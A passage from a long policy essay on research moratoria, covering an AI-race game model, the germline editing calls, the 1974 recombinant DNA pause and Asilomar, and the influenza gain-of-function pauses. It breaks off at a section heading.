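The curse also works in reverse when any one group can block a decision. If a moratorium needs the consent of all ten groups to end, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking a safe experiment dangerous, there is a 65 percent chance that the moratorium will continue unnecessarily.

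One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. Because scientists now win prizes for being original and first, Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the danger has grown. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

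### Stopping alone

If one of the ten groups stops on its own, the chance that somebody does the experiment falls only from 65 percent to 61 percent, and the other nine may recruit its staff and publish first. This race problem can arise even when the groups agree about the risk, because all ten might know that the experiment is dangerous and each might still prefer to continue for as long as the others do. A request to everyone is more attractive, because each group gives up the same thing and the danger disappears if all of them comply. Each group then needs some assurance that the others have stopped.

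People often raise this problem about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected in 2025 that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) answers with a mathematical model in which two rival states may choose a moratorium for purely selfish reasons.

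Each state decides once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which would be a catastrophe for both. Roussel and colleagues based the 15 percent loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it wins, it wins safely. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. The harm from a catastrophe is C, so a C of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

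Suppose the two states are evenly matched. If both pause, each has a half chance of winning and expects 0.5. If one breaks the pause, its chance of winning rises to about 82 percent, and it expects:

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This equals 0.5 when C is about 1.6. If the harm is greater than that, neither state gains by breaking a joint pause. But a state whose rival is already racing will pause only if C is above about 8.9, because pausing would probably mean losing. Between the two values, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

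The table applies the model's formulas to evenly matched states under different conditions. "Uncertainty" means not knowing what it takes to build superintelligence, which makes a sprint less likely to decide the race.

| Conditions | Harm above which a joint pause is stable | Harm above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
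| Winner takes everything, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent of the benefit, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A large lead changes the result. Under the conditions in the first row, a state with a 95 percent chance of winning would pause whatever its rival did, because it would probably win anyway. The rival would still race unless C was above about 3.9.

A government that equated loss of control with human extinction would surely put the harm above 8.9, so its decision to pause depends mostly on whether it accepts the 15 percent figure. The model uses this figure for both the danger of racing and the speed that racing gains. If a government expects the same gain in speed but puts the danger at 1 percent, the thresholds in the first row rise to about 38 and 171. Disagreement about the size of the risk therefore weakens both the selfish and the altruistic case for a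 moratorium.

A "pause" in this model is also closer to a very careful slowdown. Even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence with no risk at all, which assumes that extra time is enough to make the technology safe. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they left out repeated decisions, additional countries, domestic politics and differences in what each state believes about the harm. As evidence that states increasingly fear the harm, they cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against military supremacy. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

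### The calls over germline editing

The debate over heritable genome editing, or germline editing, shows who signs calls for a moratorium and who refuses. The main tool is CRISPR, which scientists adapted from a bacterial defense against viruses. It uses a short strand of RNA to guide a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. Because CRISPR is cheap and simple enough for a fertility clinic to use, it greatly increased the number of people who could attempt germline editing on their own.

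| Call | Who made it | What would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, March 2015 | Edward Lanphier and four co-authors | All editing of human embryos, even for research | No fixed term |
| *Science*, 2015 | David Baltimore, Jennifer Doudna and others, after a meeting in Napa, California | Attempts to create edited children; laboratory research would continue | Until researchers understood safety and effectiveness, "if ever" |
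| *Nature*, March 2019 | 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries | Attempts to create edited children | About five years, then only under set conditions |
| Joint statement, May 2025 | Three gene and cell therapy organizations | Attempts to create edited children | Ten years |

Most scientists did hold back after 2015. The main exception was He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who edited the embryos of twins born in 2018 to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. This looks like the unilateralist's curse, since one person's judgment overrode the field's restraint. But he does not quite fit the model, which assumes selfless actors. Christian (2022), in *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, reports that commentators attribute the experiment to investors' money, a wish to be first,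 and real sympathy for people with HIV.

The 2019 signatories hoped to prevent a repetition. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier, who had developed CRISPR as an editing tool with Doudna, and Eric Lander, who ran the Broad Institute, a genetics research center. According to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*, a country could permit a particular use after the five years if it had held a robust debate, judged the use justifiable and found a consensus in society. The heads of the American and British science academies wrote in support.

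Doudna did not sign, although she had backed the 2015 call. In *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes*, she told Scientific American that the time for a moratorium had passed and that the field now needed binding rules with penalties, such as loss of funding and a ban on publishing. She also objected that a moratorium "is of indefinite length and provides no pathway toward possible responsible use". That was unfair to the proposal, which had a five-year term, although its demand for a social consensus could have kept the prohibition in place for much longer.

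Her point about penalties is stronger, because a voluntary pause works only if even the most optimistic scientist obeys it, and He Jiankui had already ignored one. Baltimore, who had led the 2015 call in *Science*, also opposed the moratorium, as did the Harvard scientists George Daley and George Church. They thought nobody could enforce it or had clear authority to end it. Church added that existing laws in the United States, China and elsewhere were already stricter than the proposal.

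In their 2025 statement, the three organizations tried to answer the complaint about enforcement. According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they asked for stronger national and international prohibitions, for institutions to deny money and academic rewards to those who break them, and for limits on access to the necessary equipment and materials. They repeated the call that November, after news reports about companies trying to make heritable editing acceptable, in *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), from the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), one of the three. Others still prefer rules to a moratorium. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) covers an October article in the medical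 journal *JAMA* by Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, who want scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight.

### Why only some scientists sign

Different estimates of risk and benefit explain part of the split. Scientists who disagreed with Lanphier in 2015 accepted that embryo editing needed wide discussion, but thought the chance to eliminate inherited diseases justified continuing the research. In *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, a medical ethicist argues that overly strict conditions for future trials would stifle a young science with great potential benefits. In 2019, however, the two sides hardly differed in their risk estimates. Doudna thought researchers were nowhere near being able to edit embryos safely, and Church was not particularly in favor of germline editing, but both rejected the moratorium because they thought it was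 the wrong way to restrain people.

There is better evidence that some signatories wanted to protect their own work. Lanphier was chief executive of Sangamo BioSciences, which was developing treatments that edit patients' blood cells without changing the genes their children would inherit. He and his co-authors said they feared that work on embryos would provoke a "public outcry" and hold back such treatments, as Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* reported. He also chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents more than 400 companies, research institutions and patient groups and helped to organize the 2025 call. The 2025 statement warned that premature heritable editing could damage the credibility of all genomic medicine. One of the organizers, David Barrett, saw no compelling medical need for heritable editing when gene therapy already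 worked.

These organizations would lose little from a pause on heritable editing, and might gain from one. Their safety concerns may still be sincere and correct. People on the other side had interests too. In 2015 Xingxu Huang of ShanghaiTech University was seeking permission to edit discarded human embryos, work that Lanphier's proposal would have stopped. Christian points out that many leading CRISPR researchers have founded, advise or own shares in companies, and that the details are often hard to find. He does not accuse anyone of corruption, and he admits that evidence of actual bias is very hard to get. A financial interest in gene editing could lead a scientist to support or oppose a moratorium, depending on which kind of editing it would stop.

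Scientists may also restrain themselves to avoid government regulation. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, describes the 2015 restrictions as partly an attempt to build trust. By restricting their own work, scientists would show the public and politicians that they were acting responsibly and did not need more regulation from outside. His best evidence is from Paul Berg, who led the call in the 1970s for a pause on recombinant DNA and later wrote that scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". This motive fits the later calls on germline editing less well, because the 2019 signatories wanted governments to impose the moratorium and the 2025 organizations asked for tougher laws. People who mainly want to protect other kinds of gene therapy have little to fear from a law that covers only heritable editing.

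A moratorium can also attract people who disagree about what should follow it. Marcy Darnovsky, who headed the advocacy group Center for Genetics and Society, wanted a permanent prohibition but supported the aims of the 2019 proposal. Lander was deeply skeptical of editing to enhance children, but could see a case for editing when parents would otherwise be certain to pass on a disease. The signatories wrote that "no outcomes should be foreclosed", so neither Darnovsky nor Lander had to give up anything important for the time being. But supporters who wanted different outcomes are unlikely to agree on when the moratorium should end.

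### What safety data can and cannot settle

Some of the uncertainty about germline editing is technical. The editing enzyme sometimes cuts DNA that only resembles the target, and some cells in an embryo may go unedited. Researchers can study these errors in embryos that they never implant. In June 2026 Chemical & Engineering News covered experiments in which base editing, a newer technique, fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others. ISCT noted that two of the moratorium's backers had commented on the results.

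Guttinger argues that scientists cannot study other risks this way. Those who pause a technology typically plan to contain it and then investigate it safely. To contain edited embryos, they need only agree not to implant them. But even a perfectly accurate edit can have unexpected effects, because one stretch of DNA may have several functions. The gene that He Jiankui tried to disable, for instance, also helps the immune system to fight West Nile virus. Such effects might appear at any age, so a complete test would require edited embryos to grow into adults, which the moratorium forbids. Animal experiments would help, but Guttinger doubts that anyone would accept them as the final test. In his view, the promise of a safe way forward is therefore partly false, which weakens the ban as a way to earn trust.

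His standard is demanding, because every new drug also needs a first trial in people. He shows that some risk would remain at the end of any moratorium, but research in the meantime could reduce it. Heritable editing is still harder to justify than an ordinary drug trial, because the future child cannot consent and may pass the change on.

Even if germline editing were perfectly safe, much of the dispute would remain. The 2019 signatories worried that people with disabilities might face more stigma, that parents might feel pressure to enhance their children, and that unequal access would widen inequality. They also expected many religious groups to object to redesigning human biology at all. Darnovsky called germline editing unsafe, unnecessary and socially dangerous, and better safety data would answer only the first of those objections. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Calling for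 “More than a Moratorium” on Human Germline Modification* quotes Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study science policy, as writing that the answer "does not lie in the technological details of CRISPR".

The announcement of the 2025 call (ISCT, 2025) cites the lack of safety evidence and of a global ethical consensus, and the small number of medical uses given improvements in other therapies. Bruce Levine, who chairs the society's ethics committee, said that scientists lacked the tools to make the procedure safe now and "for at least the next 10 years". His estimate explains the length of the moratorium if safety is the obstacle, but there is no similar reason to expect an ethical consensus by 2035.

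### Who gets to define the question

If the dispute is partly about values, it matters who decides what the moratorium is for. In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology), Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha argue that scientists keep control of these decisions by reducing them to the risks they know best. Once the question is whether an experiment is safe, the public has to defer to experts, and people who raise other concerns seem not to understand the science. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 were making public policy "in private".

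Christian also points out that Doudna and others have described their aim as a "responsible pathway" to clinical use, which takes for granted that a responsible use exists. There is some evidence that official opinion moved in this direction. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council, which observed that after the 2015 summit the prevailing position changed from forbidding heritable editing while the risks were unknown to permitting it if researchers could determine the risks accurately. The summit had also asked for broad societal consensus.

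The criticism applies best to the early discussions. Eighteen people, mostly biologists, attended the Napa meeting in January 2015, although they recommended wider public discussion. The 2019 signatories made public debate a condition for ending the moratorium, and patients, religious leaders and bioethicists took part in the conference that led to the 2025 call, but the organizers chose whom to invite. If the decision is opened to everyone and requires consensus, a determined minority can keep a moratorium in place, including one that denies treatment to families with a serious inherited disease.

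South Africa is now trying a broader process. Its National Health Research Ethics Council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates called for wider consultation. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes the national meeting in Pretoria in October that began this consultation. Participants discussed what safeguards heritable editing would need and whether it could ever be acceptable.

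## A pause that led to agreement: recombinant DNA

People who propose pauses on influenza research or germline editing often point to the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. Biologists stopped some of these experiments for about seven months, then met at Asilomar and agreed on conditions for starting again. They never agreed on how dangerous the work was. Most of the evidence about the danger came later, from research done under the new rules.

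### From one experiment to a public letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry foreign genes into animal cells. The virus causes tumors in hamsters, and it had contaminated early polio vaccines that millions of people received. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, planned to join SV40 genes to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and put the result into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human intestine. By June, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she had isolated the plasmid and shown that *E. coli* would take it up.

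That month Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) reports that Pollack advised Berg to choose a carrier that could not grow in "a bug that grows in your gut". Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981. Berg was indignant, but he consulted other scientists, and some felt he should wait until they knew more. By autumn he had postponed putting SV40 into *E. coli*.

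He and Pollack then organized a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, on the hazards of tumor viruses. The participants found no evidence that any known laboratory virus caused human cancer, or that the contaminated vaccine had raised cancer rates. They disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, answered that the dead might be people who had no part in the work and would get none of the fame.

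Berg's restraint soon mattered less because the technique became easy. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used an enzyme that leaves matching "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, which lets researchers join DNA from almost any two sources. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Berg as saying that this "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Other laboratories began asking for plasmids, and Time's *DOOMSDAY* (1977) reports that some were planning the same tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up. The unilateralist's curse had become a practical problem, so Berg addressed his next request to everyone.

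In June 1973, scientists who had heard about Boyer's results at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee in April 1974. One member, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do the experiments.

### What the letter deferred

The committee published its request that July. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, David Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

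| Kind of experiment | Request |
|---|---|
| Type 1: giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that their strain does not already have, or creating combinations of resistance unknown in nature | Defer |
| Type 2: joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA | Defer |
| Joining animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh carefully, because animal DNA often contains sequences found in tumor viruses |
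| Other recombinant DNA work | No restriction |

The signers wrote that they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might delay or end some worthwhile research. They also asked the NIH to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

The pause could end once scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Biologists could work on both conditions themselves, whereas the end of California's nuclear moratorium depends on a federal decision. They could also meet the second condition without finding out how large the risk was.

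Some signers were also concerned about their own fields. Fredrickson recounts that Cohen, who worked on plasmids, learned that no plasmid specialist had attended the committee's meeting. He feared that the restrictions would fall mainly on his research and threatened to write a separate letter, so Berg invited him to sign.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many protested. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, gave up experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for wider restrictions. The French government enforced a similar pause through its research grants. In Britain, the bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson called the American statement pompous, partly because *Nature* had accidentally dropped a word, which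 made the moratorium appear to cover his long-standing work. Compliance was probably easier because the pause was narrow, a meeting date had been set, and most of the laboratories depended on public money.

### What nobody knew at Asilomar

About 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar on February 24, 1975. They did not know how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, or whether added DNA would help or hinder them. They also did not know whether animal genes would work inside bacteria, or whether bacteria that carried such genes could infect people. They were afraid to do some of the experiments that could have answered these questions.

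Three working groups had prepared recommendations. Richard Novick's group, on plasmids, brought a long, cautious scheme that sorted experiments into many classes. The group on animal viruses wrote two pages, in which all but one member said that most work could proceed under existing rules for moderately dangerous tumor viruses. The exception was Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who studied hybrids of SV40 and other viruses. He wanted researchers to wait until they had safer carriers for the viral DNA, and within a day the group had moved toward his position. The third group put experiments on random fragments of animal DNA in its highest hazard class because the fragments might include hidden viruses. This dismayed researchers without high-security laboratories.

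Anderson asked the members of the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. He and another British scientist, William Smith, had tested K12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, in the human intestine. They reported that it was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The plasmid group had made calculations along similar lines, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb them.

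Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, asked him what had changed in six months. Watson complained that nobody could measure the risks, which Singer's side saw as a reason for caution. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, feared that the recommendations would become law.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that the government would insist on having a say. Berg later recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". Fredrickson thinks the warning made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun, so concern for their own independence helped produce the agreement.

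The organizers wrote a draft statement overnight. The next morning Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, proposed the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority raised their hands in favor. Only four or five people opposed the statement as a whole, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Anderson voted for the statement only because he had not had time to consider everything and so could not be completely negative. The vote showed broad support for resuming work under rules, but it did not show that the scientists agreed on the size of the risk.

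### Matching containment to a guess

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, acknowledged that scientists' assessments of the risks "may differ". Their solution was to match the strength of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment, and to revise the match as scientists learned more. They set out four levels and a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet:

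| Level | Examples of experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Most DNA from animal viruses; DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, weakened bacteria |
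| High | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, cultures above 10 liters that could make harmful products | Not to be done with existing containment |

Brenner was the main advocate of using weakened bacteria, an approach called biological containment. Researchers would breed a strain that needed special laboratory conditions to live, and combine it with plasmids or viruses that could not move to other hosts. If someone spilled a culture or swallowed some, the organisms would die. Berg and colleagues expected such strains to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

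The earlier funder example shows why this let people who disagreed accept the same rules. One camp put the risk at 0.1 percent and the other at 5 percent, while the break-even risk was 1 percent. Suppose a weakened bacterium cuts the chance of harm by a factor of a thousand. The estimates fall to 0.0001 percent and 0.005 percent, both far below the break-even risk, so the funder can go ahead without knowing which camp is right. Even a sixfold reduction would be enough if it cost little.

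Both camps would still have to believe that the containment works. But researchers can test containment more easily, for example by counting how many weakened bacteria survive in an animal's gut, than they can estimate the chance that some unknown hybrid will cause an epidemic. The weak point is the ranking of experiments, because if everyone had wrongly placed a dangerous experiment in the "low" category, researchers would have done it with too little protection.

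### The 1976 NIH guidelines

The day after the conference, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. The NIH issued its full guidelines on June 23, 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. Time describes the physical levels as running from P1, ordinary laboratory precautions for work such as putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli*, to P4, sealed laboratories for work with animal tumor viruses or primate cells. For the second biological level, researchers had to show that no more than about 1 in 100 million of the weakened organisms would survive, or pass on the added DNA, outside the laboratory. Curtiss bred a K12 strain to meet this requirement. It needed nutrients the gut does not supply, and bile could kill it.

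The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants, but private companies followed them voluntarily. The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) quotes the guidelines' admission that, without firm data, the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on".

The agreement among scientists did not settle the matter for the public or for lawmakers. That same summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory and imposed a three-month moratorium of its own. A board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and the city then turned the NIH guidelines into local law. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

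### Testing the weakened bacterium

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess K12, a laboratory strain of E. coli. Doctors had cultured the strain from a patient in the 1920s, and after half a century in laboratories it could no longer settle in a healthy intestine. Researchers had also added known disease genes to K12 without turning it into an effective pathogen. This was good evidence that a random piece of foreign DNA would not make it one either, since an organism needs many traits together to cause an epidemic.

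Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the meeting, wrote to the NIH that the participants had unanimously agreed that adding DNA to K12 could not turn it into an epidemic pathogen. Several participants objected that his letter left out a second danger, that K12 might pass the DNA to hardier wild strains before it died. The participants had reached no consensus on that danger.

At the NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested a scenario close to the one Pollack had originally feared by putting a complete tumor virus into *E. coli*. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumors in newborn hamsters. Because mice produce antibodies after even a tiny dose, the test would reveal a small amount of escaping virus. They joined the virus's DNA to plasmids, put these into weakened K12, and fed the living bacteria to mice or injected them.

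None of the mice became infected. Purified DNA from the plasmids infected mice only after the researchers cut the viral part free. In a related test, the team used a virus that infects bacteria as the carrier. When this virus contained two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, injections infected some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself. Purified recombinant DNA also caused tumors in some newborn hamsters.

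The experiments showed that cloning a tumor virus in K12 made it much harder for the virus to infect an animal. They covered only one virus and could not rule out every toxin or every transfer to wild bacteria. According to Grist, the NIH nevertheless declared in 1979 that "this form of research is perfectly safe", a claim that went further than the evidence.

Grist also reports a harsher criticism from Susan Wright, a historian of science who wrote *Molecular Politics*. She found the transcript of a planning meeting at which one scientist said that using known pathogens would make more sense scientifically but would be a mistake politically. Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright says that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumors and that no major journal published the disturbing results. Her evidence that politics influenced the design is strong.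 Her charge of concealment is weaker, because Rowe and Martin's team reported the hamster tumors caused by recombinant DNA in *Science* in September 1979.

The NIH first relaxed its rules substantially at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments with K12 to the lowest containment level. A member of its advisory committee had objected that weakened strains had survived in people at higher levels than expected, and that nobody had done the more demanding tests with wild bacteria. Some scientists wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary. The NIH kept them mandatory, but by about 1982 it had left most supervision to local institutions.

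### What the pause produced

The seven-month pause was too short for scientists to learn much about the hazards. Anderson and Smith's tests on K12 were the main new evidence at Asilomar, and it is unclear whether the moratorium prompted them. The Falmouth meeting took place more than two years after the pause ended, and the first polyoma results appeared four years after it ended.

Much of the reassurance came from the research itself. In 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, which he never published, saying that more than 250 studies had found "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". By the reasoning used earlier for trouble-free laboratory runs, 250 studies without harm could rule out only risks above about 1 in 80 per study. They could also have missed cancers, which might take decades to appear.

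Evidence about how the danger would have to arise was more informative. In 1977, teams led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, who had both been at Asilomar, discovered that genes in higher organisms often contain interruptions that the cell must edit out. Bacteria cannot do this, so many animal genes will not work in them unless a scientist removes the interruptions first. Researchers also found signs that bacteria and higher organisms sometimes exchange DNA in nature, which made the laboratory hybrids seem less novel.

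The pause produced the containment system, so it met the second part of its end condition but not the first. In the preface to his later memoir, Fredrickson writes that the rules then "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to find out the actual risks. The polyoma tests, for instance, had to wait for a P4 laboratory.

The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, estimates in the memoir's foreword that Asilomar and the guidelines together set the field back by two or three years at most. He thinks the larger mistake was issuing the 1976 guidelines without a clear procedure for revising them, so any proposal to relax them looked like a violation. By early 1979 even Singer, one of the first to urge caution, complained that the NIH was moving too slowly.

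### Regrets and objections

Watson came to think there should have been no moratorium. He called it "a silly emotional response" and said he had been a "jackass" to sign the letter. He had a point about the size of the danger, since no recombinant organism caused the epidemics people feared. Walters answers that nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm in 1973 or 1975, so caution was reasonable then even if it proved unnecessary. Lederberg's worry about legislation was partly justified, because cities passed laws and Congress came close. But the public might have reacted more strongly if scientists had said nothing and an outsider had raised the alarm.

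Other critics thought the rules were too weak. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped to reveal the structure of DNA, wrote in *Science* in June 1976 that "you cannot recall a new form of life". He thought it foolish to use a bacterium that lives in people for such experiments, and he objected to letting the NIH regulate research that it also funded. Later evidence that the weakened K12 strain dies out resolves much of his concern about irreversibility, but not his objection to the NIH's role.

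The most lasting objection is that the scientists discussed only accidents. Mertz had worried from the start that gene splicing could lead to eugenics. Science for the People, an activist group that included prominent biologists, sent an open letter to Asilomar saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, told them that weighing the benefits against the risks was "a social decision". Two years later the biologist Ethan Signer said on television that the real issue was whether anyone should do the work at all.

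Leaving these questions out probably made agreement possible, because laboratory containment could not have resolved a dispute about eugenics. But it also left a serious gap, because rules against accidental escape don't stop people who intend to cause harm. In the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly began using genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

Berg changed his mind about the danger but was less sure whether the moratorium had been a mistake. By 1977 he was fighting the proposed laws, and he told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". That March an interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out. He said it had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again. In his unpublished 1978 letter he called the original fears exaggerated and unwarranted. In old age he was proud of Asilomar,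 though he still thought the organizers had been amateurs. He said they had "bungled things" but had "built some sort of edifice".

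## Pauses that left the dispute open: influenza research

Biologists at Asilomar agreed on how to contain recombinant DNA even though they disagreed about how dangerous it was, but influenza researchers have not reached a similar agreement. They voluntarily paused some of their most worrying experiments in 2012, and the US government stopped funding similar work from 2014 to 2017 and again in 2025. By the third pause, scientists still had not agreed on how likely a laboratory was to start a pandemic. In one published exchange, their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million.

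The dispute began with H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, submitted papers on altered versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Supporters saw the results as a warning that such a change might also happen in nature, while critics worried that the new viruses might escape or that somebody might misuse the published details.

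### Sixty days that became a year

Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that a US advisory board on biosecurity first asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone cause harm. In January 2012, while the papers were still unpublished, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended the research as safe and important, but offered 60 days for discussion because of the intense public debate.

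In March the board reversed its position and recommended publishing revised versions of both papers in full, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Governments still had no rules for such work, so the researchers extended the pause. In October, Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped to fund both studies, wrote that the pause should continue until policymakers had settled why anyone should do these experiments and how to report them. A few weeks later, three leading influenza researchers called for work to resume, saying that some countries had met the conditions for restarting and others were close.

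The original signatories and one new one declared the pause over in January 2013. A month later, the US health department issued its funding rules for H5N1. The rules required officials above the funding agency to approve each project, and researchers had to show that no safer method could answer the same question. The altered virus also had to be one that could evolve naturally. Epstein considers this the most important requirement, because a virus that would never evolve naturally creates a danger without helping anyone prepare for a natural one.

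Nobody had to estimate the chance of a pandemic before the work could restart. The pause gave governments time to write rules, and by that standard it partly succeeded. But the scientists who thought the experiments were too dangerous had no new reason to change their minds.

### Two statements and a funding pause

In 2014 American government laboratories reported several mistakes. Staff had sent out live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and accidentally contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. These incidents showed that even the country's leading laboratories made serious errors, although none involved viruses that scientists had made more transmissible.

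Two groups of scientists responded with opposing statements. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that research on dangerous pathogens was essential and could be done safely. It added that the results are often unexpected, which makes risks and benefits "difficult to assess accurately". Both groups therefore accepted that good estimates were lacking, but the Cambridge Working Group saw this as a reason to stop, while Scientists for Science saw it as a reason to doubt that an assessment would settle much.

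On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause would last until the government completed a broad review and adopted a new policy. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

The pause was narrow. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, counted 18 affected projects among more than 250 NIH-funded projects on these viruses. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH director Francis Collins later put the number of paused studies at 21. Officials eventually exempted 10 of them case by case.

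### Where a factor of 40 million came from

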